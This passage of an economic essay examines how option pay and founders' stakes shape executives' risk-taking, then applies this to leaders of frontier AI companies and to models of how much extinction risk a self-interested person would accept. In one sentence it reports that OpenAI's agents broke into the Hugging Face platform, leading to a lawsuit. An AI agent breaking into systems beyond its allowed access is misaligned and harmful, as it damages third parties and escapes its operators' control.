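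Carline and colleagues studied the same accounting change and got the opposite answer. In a sample of 1,327 companies from 1999 to 2011, they compared companies whose option costs had been above the median with the rest. They also measured risk differently, because a share price reflects many things that managers don't control. They treated each company as a collection of businesses and calculated how volatile that collection would be if each business moved with its industry. On this measure, risk at the heavy users of options fell by about 8 percentage points relative to the others, a fifth of its earlier average.

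These companies opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones, but did not cut research, acquisitions or capital spending. The new lines were in industries where investors valued companies less highly relative to their assets. Carline and colleagues take this to mean that executives gave up good opportunities to avoid risk.

Technology companies used options heavily, and their shares were exceptionally volatile during the dot-com boom and crash, before the change. Some of the decline may just reflect that volatility fading. But Carline and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before 2005, and the result held when they compared only companies of similar size, age and profitability within the same industry.

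Oil producers can *hedge* against falling prices, for example by fixing in advance the price at which they will sell their oil. Bakke, Mahmudi, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk*, collected the hedging positions of independent oil and gas producers from 2003 to 2007. Producers that had paid their chief executives in options hedged far more after the accounting change. Hedging reflects managers' decisions more directly than share-price volatility does, so this evidence carries more weight than the small number of companies might suggest.

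### Executives who suddenly faced a large liability

Gormley and colleagues looked for an unexpected change in risk, rather than a change in pay, and asked whether executives with different pay responded differently.

The US National Toxicology Program publishes a list of substances that cause cancer. When it adds a chemical that a company's workers have already handled, the company suddenly faces possible lawsuits and costly regulation. A typical liability is around 5% of a company's assets, and a loss that large makes the median company 30 times as likely to fall into financial distress. Gormley and colleagues studied 32 chemicals added after 1983. The sample of companies was small. Computerwoche's *Daredevil Execs?*, a press account of an early draft, reports 69.

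In an illustrative calculation, Gormley and colleagues consider an executive with γ = 2 who would value 50,000 options and 2,500 shares equally. He prefers more risk if he holds the options. He also minds less if risk rises above his preferred level, because the extra volatility raises the options' average payoff, which partly offsets the added uncertainty. The study's design relies on the implication that an executive with high vega should do less to bring risk back down after a shock.

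The data fit this prediction. The variance of the exposed companies' share returns (the square of their volatility) rose by about 60% after the listing. The increase was about one and a half times as large where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. Executives with high vega reduced debt less, put aside less cash, made fewer acquisitions to diversify, and cut research less. Nobody had designed their pay with the new liability in mind, so the liability can't explain their high vega.

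The shock also showed how much risk affects pay. Boards lowered the vega and delta of new awards almost immediately, but a sitting chief executive's total holdings took three to five years to reflect the change. Comparing pay with risk at an ordinary time would have mixed this effect with the effect of pay on risk.

Among studies of executive pay, this one comes closest to the situation of a developer whose product might cause a disaster, because the company faced ruin over harm to other people. But the workers had already handled the chemical, so none of these decisions changed their chances of getting cancer. Gormley and colleagues measured how hard executives worked to protect the company's finances, so their results don't show whether high vega would make an executive less careful about workers' safety.

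### Pay rises that came on a schedule

The ideal test would assign options to executives at random. American boards often set option grants for about two years at a time, which let Shue and Townsend come close to this. Their data cover chief executives of roughly 1,500 large companies between 1992 and 2010.

Under a *fixed-value* plan, the chief executive receives options worth the same amount each year until the plan ends. The next grant is about 15% larger on average. Nine times out of ten, a new plan lasts as long as the previous one, so Shue and Townsend could predict the year of the increase from past plans alone. They used the predicted year even when the increase came in a different year, so a board that brought an increase forward to encourage a particular gamble would not distort the results.

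A *fixed-number* plan grants the same number of options each year, so a grant is worth more if the share price has risen. When a whole industry's shares rise, chief executives on these plans receive more valuable grants through no action of their own, while those on fixed-value plans do not. Shue and Townsend compared how risk changed in the two groups.

Both methods gave much the same answer. A 10% larger grant raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8–4.2%. At a typical company, this would take annual volatility from 29% to about 30%. Volatility didn't rise in predicted years without an increase in option pay, so the timing of the plans alone does not seem to explain the result. The result also doesn't seem to come from larger grants making executives richer, and so perhaps more tolerant of risk, because the effect remained after Shue and Townsend allowed for changes in total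 pay.

Gormley and colleagues had criticised an earlier draft for assuming that boards choose the type and length of these plans without thinking about the consequences. The two methods depend on different assumptions, so their agreement is a reasonable answer to that criticism.

Nearly half of the extra volatility came from additional debt, and there was no clear change in investment. Borrowing makes a company's shares more volatile even if the company does not change what it produces or how. The added risk falls on lenders rather than bystanders. The increase in volatility was about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change risk besides borrowing, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

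Consistent with Ross's theory, a new grant had three to five times as much effect when it was large relative to the options an executive already held. An executive who already has many options has more to lose, so further options embolden him less. Shue and Townsend studied increases of only about 10–15%, and they warn that a very large grant could even lead an undiversified executive to take less risk.

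Together, the better-designed studies suggest that options usually lead executives to take somewhat more risk. The null result of Hayes and colleagues is a reason to expect a modest effect that depends on the rest of the pay package.

### Large losses and other people's money

Higher volatility can mean more large gains as well as more large losses, so Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, looked at the two separately. Companies whose chief executives had more of their pay in options invested more heavily and had more large gains and more large losses, but the large losses outnumbered the large gains. An option holder who doesn't bear the losses could be expected to accept such bets. However, the finding is a correlation, and a board might also grant many options because the company is already in trouble and needs someone to attempt a rescue.

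Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets which contract. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm, Jean-Robert Tyran and Erik Wengström (2020) had a large and varied group of participants make risky choices on behalf of others. Participants took more risk when a bonus contract or a contest with other decision-makers rewarded it, apparently without much concern for those who would bear the losses. Personality made some difference, but ordinary people behaved this way, so risk-taking in finance can be explained without assuming that the industry attracts unusually callous people.

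In an experiment by Mathieu Lefebvre and Ferdinand Vieider (2014), participants played chief executives in a setting where any risk was bad for shareholders. As expected, those paid in options took more risk than those paid in shares. But those paid in shares also took a lot of risk, even though their interests matched the shareholders'. Lefebvre and Vieider attribute this to people's taste for long shots and their willingness to gamble when they are likely to lose anyway.

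Such experiments are much better at isolating the effect of convexity than at predicting what an executive will do. A participant who stands to win or lose a modest sum has little reason to be cautious, so the magnification effect almost disappears. For a chief executive with most of his wealth in one company, that effect may be stronger than the effect of convexity. The experiments do show, as the corporate data can't, that many people will expose strangers to losses when a contract rewards them for it, even when no lender, board or share price is involved.

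### The bankers of 2008

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) studied nearly a hundred large American banks and found that those whose chief executives had received more options or larger cash bonuses did no worse in the 2008 financial crisis than the others. They were testing the common view that blamed the crisis on bankers whose pay rewarded gains and ignored losses. The chief executives had also kept their shares instead of selling them before the crash, and they lost about $30 million each on average.

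Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence suggests that most of these executives believed in what their banks were doing and misjudged the risk, because bankers who knew they were making a one-sided bet would have sold their shares.

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) objected that this sort of accounting leaves out the money executives had already taken home. In *The Wages of Failure*, they added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks had received from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. These sums were well above the value of the shares the executives had owned at the start, so both teams came out ahead overall even though their remaining shares lost nearly all their value.

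The two papers measure from different starting points, so both can be right. An executive might begin with shares worth $100 million, collect $200 million in bonuses and share sales over eight years, and then see his remaining shares fall from $300 million to nothing. He would have lost $300 million since the peak but still be $100 million ahead of where he began.

The first figure is better evidence of whether the executive saw the crash coming, because if he had expected it, he would have sold the rest. The second matters more for incentives. An executive who can turn each good year into cash that he keeps whatever happens next is paid under something like Taleb and Sandis's formula, which can reward him for running a small risk of collapse whether or not he foresees it.

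Holding shares may not have restrained bankers much. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found some evidence that banks did worse if their chief executives' interests were better aligned with those of shareholders. One possible reason is that banks borrow most of what they lend, and the shares of a heavily indebted company are themselves a call option on its assets. An executive whose vega is zero on the usual calculation can therefore still have a convex payoff, at the expense of the bank's creditors and of the governments that rescue them.

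A clear link between pay and risk at banks would not show which caused the other. Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman argue in *Yesterday's Heroes*, written after the crisis, that a riskier bank may have to pay more to attract managers who dislike risk. High pay would then accompany high risk even if boards did their job properly and managers had no control over the risk. Robert DeYoung, Emma Peng and Meng Yan (2013) tried to separate the two directions of causation, using large American commercial banks from 1994 to 2006. They found that chief executives responded to incentives by taking more risk, and that boards also adjusted pay to restrain excessive risk.

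The case against bankers' pay is therefore plausible but unproven. Pay could have encouraged executives to take risks they thought were sensible, which would produce the pattern both papers describe.

### From a salaried executive to a founder

A founder usually holds shares, often bought for almost nothing. These behave like options whose fixed price is far below the current share price. Their value rises and falls almost dollar for dollar with the company's, and extra volatility adds almost nothing. Unless the company has heavy debts, the founder is in a similar position to the executive in the third row of the options table above, who has $5 million to lose. If most of the founder's wealth is in the company and he is risk-averse, theory suggests that he should be cautious about commercial risks. How closely this fits the leaders of AI companies depends on what they own.

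Founders may also be less risk-averse than the hired executives in these studies. A hired executive has usually climbed through an established company, while a founder has chosen an occupation in which most attempts fail. Lower risk aversion would weaken the magnification effect and make founders more responsive to a large prize. The studies can't measure this difference because they compare hired chief executives only with each other.

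The larger gap is that these studies covered only commercial risks: debt, volatile shares, unhedged oil and the closure of a division. None of these threatened the executive's life. That difference also affects the theory, because an option limits its holder's losses when the share price falls but not what he loses if everyone dies.

Convex pay can then affect his decision only by changing what he gains if the project succeeds. Suppose one executive has shares and another has options on the terms of Hall's example. Each values his holding at $100 million and has no other wealth. A project will either multiply the share price by ten or kill everyone. Success would leave the first with $1 billion and the second with about $2.5 billion. If each would regard his own death as far worse than success would be good, the highest probability of extinction he accepts is roughly proportional to the utility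 he would gain from success. With logarithmic utility, the executive with options accepts a probability about 40% higher than the one with shares, for example 1.4% instead of 1%. With γ = 2, it is only about 7% higher.

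## What leaders of frontier AI companies stand to gain and lose

The leaders of the main AI companies hold very different stakes in them. Anthropic's founders each own shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Elon Musk has a pay award that could be worth about a trillion dollars. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, owns none of its shares directly.

### What they own

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50, which briefly raised its value to about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). According to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders held between 241 and 245 million shares before the sale, or about 1.3% of the company.

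SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owns his AI company, xAI, and listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Press estimates before the listing put his stake in SpaceX at roughly two fifths, which would be worth around $700 billion at that price. Because SpaceX also sells launches and satellite internet, xAI could fail without ruining him.

Tesla, Musk's car company, gave him a separate award, which its shareholders approved in November 2025. Its proxy statement describes about 424 million shares in twelve equal parts. Musk earns the first part if Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion and the last if it reaches $8.5 trillion. Each part also requires him to meet an operating target, such as delivering a million humanoid robots, putting a million robotaxis into service, or raising yearly profit before interest, tax and some other costs to as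 much as $400 billion. The shares vest after at least seven and a half years, so he would not receive them if the world ended before then.

Altman now says he should have accepted equity in OpenAI, as his co-founder Greg Brockman advised. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake*, Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, while Altman's reported salary is around $76,000 a year. Most of Altman's wealth comes from investments in other companies, including Reddit, Stripe and Helion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of conflicts between Altman's investments and his job.

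OpenAI has since put off its listing. Altman said going public now could pressure the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*). Raj also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By December, OpenAI was reportedly struggling to raise $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price*. These figures come from press accounts of private fundraising, so they are less certain than Anthropic's.

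Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is an employee of a much larger company, Alphabet, which does not publish his pay.

### How the payoff depends on the kind of holding

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion. The table shows what three people's holdings would be worth if that value changed. The founder owns 1.3% of the shares. The second person has an award with the same twelve steps in market value as Musk's, each granting 1% of the shares. The table leaves out the operating targets and other conditions. The third person earns a salary and owns shares currently worth $50 million.

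| Value of the company | Founder's shares | Milestone award | Salaried executive's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $750 billion | $9.75 billion | 0 | $25 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $19.5 billion | 0 | $50 million |
| $3 trillion | $39 billion | $90 billion | $100 million |
| $9 trillion | $117 billion | $1,080 billion | $300 million |

A project that is equally likely to double the company's value or destroy it adds nothing, on average, to the value of the founder's or the salaried executive's shares. It raises the expected payout of the milestone award from zero to $45 billion, so only the award's holder has a strongly convex payoff in the company's value.

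A founder's shares rise and fall in proportion to the company's value, so his payoff is convex only because limited liability caps what he can lose as a shareholder. Anthropic has warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Musk's overall position is less lopsided than his award, because he also owns a large block of ordinary Tesla shares that would lose value if a gamble failed. The salaried executive has the least to gain, because most of the money from a spectacular success would go to Alphabet's other shareholders. He may also lose his job if the project fails embarrassingly. For Altman, the first premise is false if it refers to OpenAI shares. He runs one of the leading companies anyway, so a convex financial payoff isn't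 necessary for someone to take the bet.

### Selling a few shares early

Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the prospectus and insiders' trading reports. Those shares were only about 1.4% of Dario Amodei's holding. The founders must wait about six months to sell a larger portion and up to a year to sell the rest.

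The sale hardly reduces a founder's exposure to the company, but it greatly improves his worst financial outcome. If he has $F$ in cash and $n$ shares at a price of $S$, his wealth is

$$W = F + nS$$

and it cannot fall below $F$ if the company fails. Suppose he has no other savings and pays no tax. He has kept about 237 million shares, which at $83 are worth $19.7 billion. He can back a commercial gamble that will either multiply the share price by ten or reduce it to zero.

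With logarithmic utility, the founder would refuse any chance of ending up with nothing if he had no cash, but with $280 million he accepts up to a 35% chance of failure. With γ = 2, he accepts at most about a 1.3% chance with the cash and again none without it. The sale would have less effect on a founder who already had a few million dollars in savings, because he would have accepted some risk before it.

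The bankers at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had built up the same protection before their firms collapsed. But this protection only works if the founder survives to spend the money, so in an extinction, $280 million in cash would be worth as little as the shares.

### The cap that OpenAI removed

OpenAI once limited the top of the payoff. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped what investors and employees could earn and assigned everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $I$ and whose stake would otherwise have been worth $V$ therefore received

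$$\min(V,\;100\,I)$$

If he had put in $10 million, he could never take out more than $1 billion. Suppose his stake was worth $900 million, and the company considered a gamble that would either double its value or wipe it out, at even odds. Without a cap, the gamble would leave the average value of his stake at $900 million. With the cap, success would bring him only $1 billion, so the average would fall to $500 million and he would want the company to avoid the gamble.

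The cap had much less effect on an investor whose returns were far below it. It would not have discouraged him from a gamble that might multiply a $10 million stake by fifty. It removed his financial interest only in the most extreme success, such as a technology that came to dominate the world economy.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a *public benefit corporation*, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Returns to investors and employees are no longer capped. Earlier that year, Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when many were competing.

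Removing the cap made the payoff steeper for Brockman, but not for Altman, who had no equity. Even for Brockman, the money the cap would have taken away may add little utility. If his γ is 2, a second $30 billion is worth very little to him once he has the first.

### Rewards that are not money

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of γ = 2, going from $20 billion to $200 billion adds only a ten-thousandth as much utility as going from $2 million to $20 million. If private spending were the only reward, AI leaders would have had little reason to take serious risks once they were rich, which is a problem for any argument that rests on wealth alone.

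They say they want other things. Amodei lost his father to a disease that later became curable, and he spoke of AI's promise for medicine when Anthropic went public, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. He also described a "rare opportunity to shape" the arrival of machine intelligence. Founders have reason to sound high-minded on such a day, so what leaders have arranged for themselves is better evidence of what they want.

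Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company they own together holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no economic rights. An independent trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

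Musk told investors in October 2025 that he wasn't going to spend the money from his Tesla award, and that he wanted enough votes to keep a strong influence over the robots he was building.

Control of a leading AI company also brings influence over governments. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, but Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Few people get to negotiate the limits of military technology through wealth alone. This influence has limits, however, as the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

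The marginal value of these rewards may fall more slowly than that of consumption. A person has limited time to enjoy a fortune, but there is no such limit on how many people's lives he can affect, and someone who wants to cure diseases may value the tenth cure about as much as the first. Some of these rewards also jump in value at a threshold. Going from 49.9% to 50.1% of the votes can decide an election, and people remember whoever did something first much better than whoever did it second. If control of a decisive technology is like this, utility could keep rising steeply long after more money has stopped mattering.

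This is a plausible guess about motives, but nobody has measured γ for power or fame. Such motives also do not necessarily make extinction risk more acceptable, since a leader who wants a place in history needs people to survive and remember him. If caring about humanity's future makes his gain from success and his loss from extinction both ten times as large, the highest probability of extinction he accepts does not change.

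A leader who only wants diseases cured has no reason to hurry if a slower or more careful rival would do it just as well. But if he wants to be the person who cures them, a rival's success feels like a loss, and that attitude makes technology races most dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### Promises to give the money away

Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offering price (reported in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The pledges are evidence against a purely selfish model. A founder with $20 billion who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left, and most of any further rise in the share price would go to charity.

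The founders can still change their minds, since Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Musk and Altman have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. That pledge isn't legally binding either.

The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. If a founder's γ is 2, falling from $20 billion to $4 billion reduces his utility by as much as losing $5,000 would for someone with $5 million. Even a fairly selfish person might accept that loss in return for public goodwill. The founders also keep control under the pledge, because their votes come from the special share, not from the equity they have promised to give away.

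If the founders intend to give the money away, they might take more commercial risk, since a charity can use its second billion dollars nearly as well as its first. But people who care enough about strangers to give them $112 billion would presumably also care whether those strangers lived. The pledges are therefore stronger evidence against the premise that nothing makes a developer consider harm to others than against the premise that his payoff is convex.

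### What they can lose short of death

AI leaders can lose their jobs. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after almost all of the staff threatened to leave. He has no equity, so he would lose most of what OpenAI gives him if he lost his job. Anthropic's founders would keep their shares if removed, and the votes attached to the special share make them harder to remove.

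A serious accident could also wipe out most of the founders' unsold wealth. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25 and reached $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That raised the value of each founder's remaining shares from about $17.5 billion to $29 billion.

Reputation can suffer even when nobody dies. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source software platform, and in November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Advocacy groups are also suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. These suits are against companies, and a leader would risk prison only if prosecutors could show that he had personally committed a crime.

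Leaders who value power or a place in history more than money may fear disgrace and dismissal more than the other losses. But a leader could lose his job, his reputation, most of his fortune and perhaps his freedom over a disaster that killed a thousand people. He would have little more to lose from one that killed a million, unless he was among the dead.

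## How much risk of death a self-interested person would accept

Even a selfish leader has a strong reason to avoid extinction, because he wants to survive. How much risk he will still accept depends on how much success would improve his life.

### The private threshold

Let $V_0$ be the value to him of the life he will have if he does not go ahead, and $V_1$ the expected value of his life if the project goes ahead and nobody dies. Being dead counts as zero. If the project kills everyone with probability $x$, going ahead is worth $(1-x)V_1$ to him, so the highest probability he accepts is

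$$x^*=1-\frac{V_0}{V_1}$$

This is his private *acceptance threshold*, the earlier $G/(G+L)$ with $V_1-V_0$ as the gain and $V_0$ as the loss. A 10% risk is worth taking only if he expects success to make the rest of his life at least 11% more valuable, and a 50% risk only if he expects success to at least double its value.

$V_1$ is an average over everything that could happen to him if he survives, including losing the race. If he has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and losing would leave him no better or worse off than he is now, then winning has to make his life more than twice as good to justify a 10% risk of death. $x$ is only the risk that his own decision adds. If a rival would otherwise expose him to the same danger, as in Tan's model, $x$ is zero and any gain is enough.

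Using the formula requires a value for being alive rather than dead. The usual utility function for γ = 2, $-1/c$, can't provide one. It is negative at every level of consumption, so if death has a utility of zero, death is better than any life. Economists fix this by adding a constant, which they estimate from how much people will pay for safety.

### What a year of life is worth

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident for $1,000 in pay. On average, one of them dies, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. It measures how people trade money against small risks, and few people would accept certain death for $10 million.

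The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If average American consumption counts as 1, this gives the following utility functions:

$$u(c)=6+\ln c\quad(\gamma=1),\qquad u(c)=7-\frac1c\quad(\gamma=2)$$

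Log utility and the γ = 2 utility function both give the average American a utility of 6. Log utility has no upper limit, but with γ = 2 a person's utility cannot exceed 7, however rich he becomes. The average American therefore already has six sevenths of the maximum under γ = 2.

Jones first imagines a society that can run a powerful AI system for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth. With log utility, society stops after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a cumulative extinction risk of 4%.

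The one-in-three figure is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the system on, even with log utility. The risk would be justified only if a year of life were worth less than five years of consumption, and it is already worth more.

In a second model, society faces all the risk at the moment it adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for different benefits.

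| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Jones calculates these figures for society as a whole, but everyone in the model is alike and faces the same odds. The equation therefore also describes one selfish person who discounts his future by 1% a year.

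The acceptable risk depends much more on γ than on the size of the gain in consumption. At γ = 2, it is only about two percentage points higher for infinite consumption than for 10% growth. At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

### A founder who is already rich

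Jones observes that the rich should be less willing than the poor to take such gambles. The founder of a leading AI company is an extreme case. Suppose he consumes 1,000 times as much as the average American, or $40 million a year, and that winning would raise this to 100,000 times the average, or $4 billion a year. His lifespan stays the same, so $V_0$ and $V_1$ are proportional to his utility in a single year.

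With log utility, winning raises the founder's utility from 12.9 to 17.5, and he would accept a risk of death of up to 26%. With γ = 2, winning raises it only from 6.999 to 6.99999, and the most he would accept is 0.014%, or about one in 7,000. The table compares him with an average American whose consumption would also rise a hundredfold. In the last column, the founder has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and otherwise his consumption stays the same.

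| Risk aversion | Average American, certain to win | Founder, certain to win | Founder, 10% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 43% | 26% | 3.4% |
| γ = 1.5 | 23% | 0.71% | 0.072% |
| γ = 2 | 14% | 0.014% | 0.0014% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the risk of death the founder would accept only from 0.0141% to 0.0143%. If utility is bounded, a convex financial payoff can't by itself explain why a very rich person would risk extinction, because he already has a very good life to lose. Even with log utility, a founder with a one-in-ten chance of winning would refuse the bet if the risk of extinction were above 10%, as some people in the industry have estimated.

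The figures for γ = 2 probably exaggerate the founder's caution. They imply that a founder with 40 years to live would pay about $11 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, while the average American would pay about $10. Rich people who ski or travel by helicopter don't seem to behave like this. Log utility implies a payment of about $21,000, which is easier to believe. But economists estimate γ from people with ordinary incomes, and nobody knows how well any of these curves describes someone who spends $40 million a year. The conclusion still holds at γ = 1.5, where the founder's threshold is below 1%.

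### Power, glory and the fear of losing

The founder's threshold would be higher if he wanted something other than money. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than commercial incentives do. This is a guess about another man's motives, but the formula can be used to calculate how strong such motives would have to be for the founder to accept a given risk. If being the person who brought about machine superintelligence would make his life a third better, he would accept a 25% risk of extinction if he were certain to win. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, he would accept about 3%.

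His threshold also rises if he would hate to see a rival succeed. If a rival's success would make his life worth 10% less to him, he would accept a 10% risk of death just to keep the life he has now. People who judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, such as being in the lead, may be more likely to feel this way.

### The hope of a much longer life

In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the threshold at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of this comes from the extra years, since the threshold would still be about 26% if AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so it doesn't lose its value as a person gets richer.

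With γ = 2, the founder accepts a 0.014% risk of death for a certain hundredfold rise in consumption. He should accept a risk of about 1%, some 70 times as high, for a 1% chance of doubling the years he has left.

The less he discounts the future, the less risk he accepts for faster growth and the more he accepts for a lower death rate. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, a selfish person who doesn't discount the future accepts a 3.5% risk for faster growth alone. This is less than the 4.9% above because he cares more about the ordinary future he might lose. If AI also halves the death rate, he accepts a 52% risk. Jones finds the same pattern for society.

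The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate for life, people would live another 1,400 years on average, against the 40 that the average person alive today can expect. Launching superintelligence at once, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if

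$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

In a broadcast interview in November 2026, Bostrom described a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years as perhaps a "quite conservative lower bound". According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible. The exact number matters little, since even 400 years would give a threshold of 90%. The chance that the treatments arrive at all matters more, but in this model even a very small chance justifies a large risk. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of gaining 1,400 years, and otherwise expected to live another 40, should accept a 25% risk of death.

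Few people would take that bet, which suggests that the simple model values distant years too highly. Bostrom changes the model in several ways to address this. For a person who discounts the future at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk of death from launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. For a 1% chance of the longer life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 25% to 0.8%.

Bostrom also considers the case where life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good, the acceptable risk of death rises from 44% to 72%. Better quality of life matters less to a founder, who already lives about as comfortably as anyone can, and it may matter less than expected even to people in poor health. Bostrom cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the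 rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. If those patients valued all months equally, they would accept no more than about an 8% risk of death for excellent health alone.

Bostrom then lets each extra year of life add less value than the one before, using a γ of 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. This lowers the 72% to 61%. (This γ applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's, which applies to consumption.) Bostrom thinks few people would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining years or dying at once. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse that bet, but would take it if the chance of dying were below 40%, which may still be more risk than most people would accept.

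### What changes if he can wait

All of these thresholds assume that the choice is now or never. If safety research is making the technology less dangerous, a self-interested person should often wait, even when launching at once would beat never launching at all. Waiting exposes him to the ordinary risk of dying before he gets the benefits. In Bostrom's first timing model, which leaves out discounting and differences in quality, he should launch once the risk of extinction has fallen to

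$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With 40 years of life against 1,400, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Highest risk at which he launches | How long he waits if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Not at all |
| 1% | 69% | Not at all |
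| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |

The 97% therefore applies only if research does not reduce the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, he should launch only once it is below 18.6%, and making life after success infinitely good would raise that threshold only to 19.2%. He has good reason to wait for the risk to fall if he can be fairly sure of living until then.

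In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research advances fastest just after developers have a full system to study. The best strategy in these models is often to build that system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a developer who expects a rival to launch next month gains nothing from the option of waiting nine years.

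### Age

Older people have less time to wait, and less to lose. Damon Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, derives a rule close to Bostrom's for an actor who cares only about surviving into a safe future. He should launch when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}$$

where λ is the yearly risk he faces in the meantime. If the danger from the technology falls by about 10% a year, someone with 40 years to live, and so a yearly risk of 2.5%, should launch at about 20%. Someone with ten years left should launch at about 50%. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of extinction of 0.1% a year, the figure is only about 1%.

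Binder points out that a safety technique could make an AI system safer but still increase the chance that everyone dies in the near future. Suppose a selfish developer would launch once the risk of death fell to 20%, and it is currently 25%. A published technique that cuts the risk to 15% would lead him to launch immediately instead of waiting.

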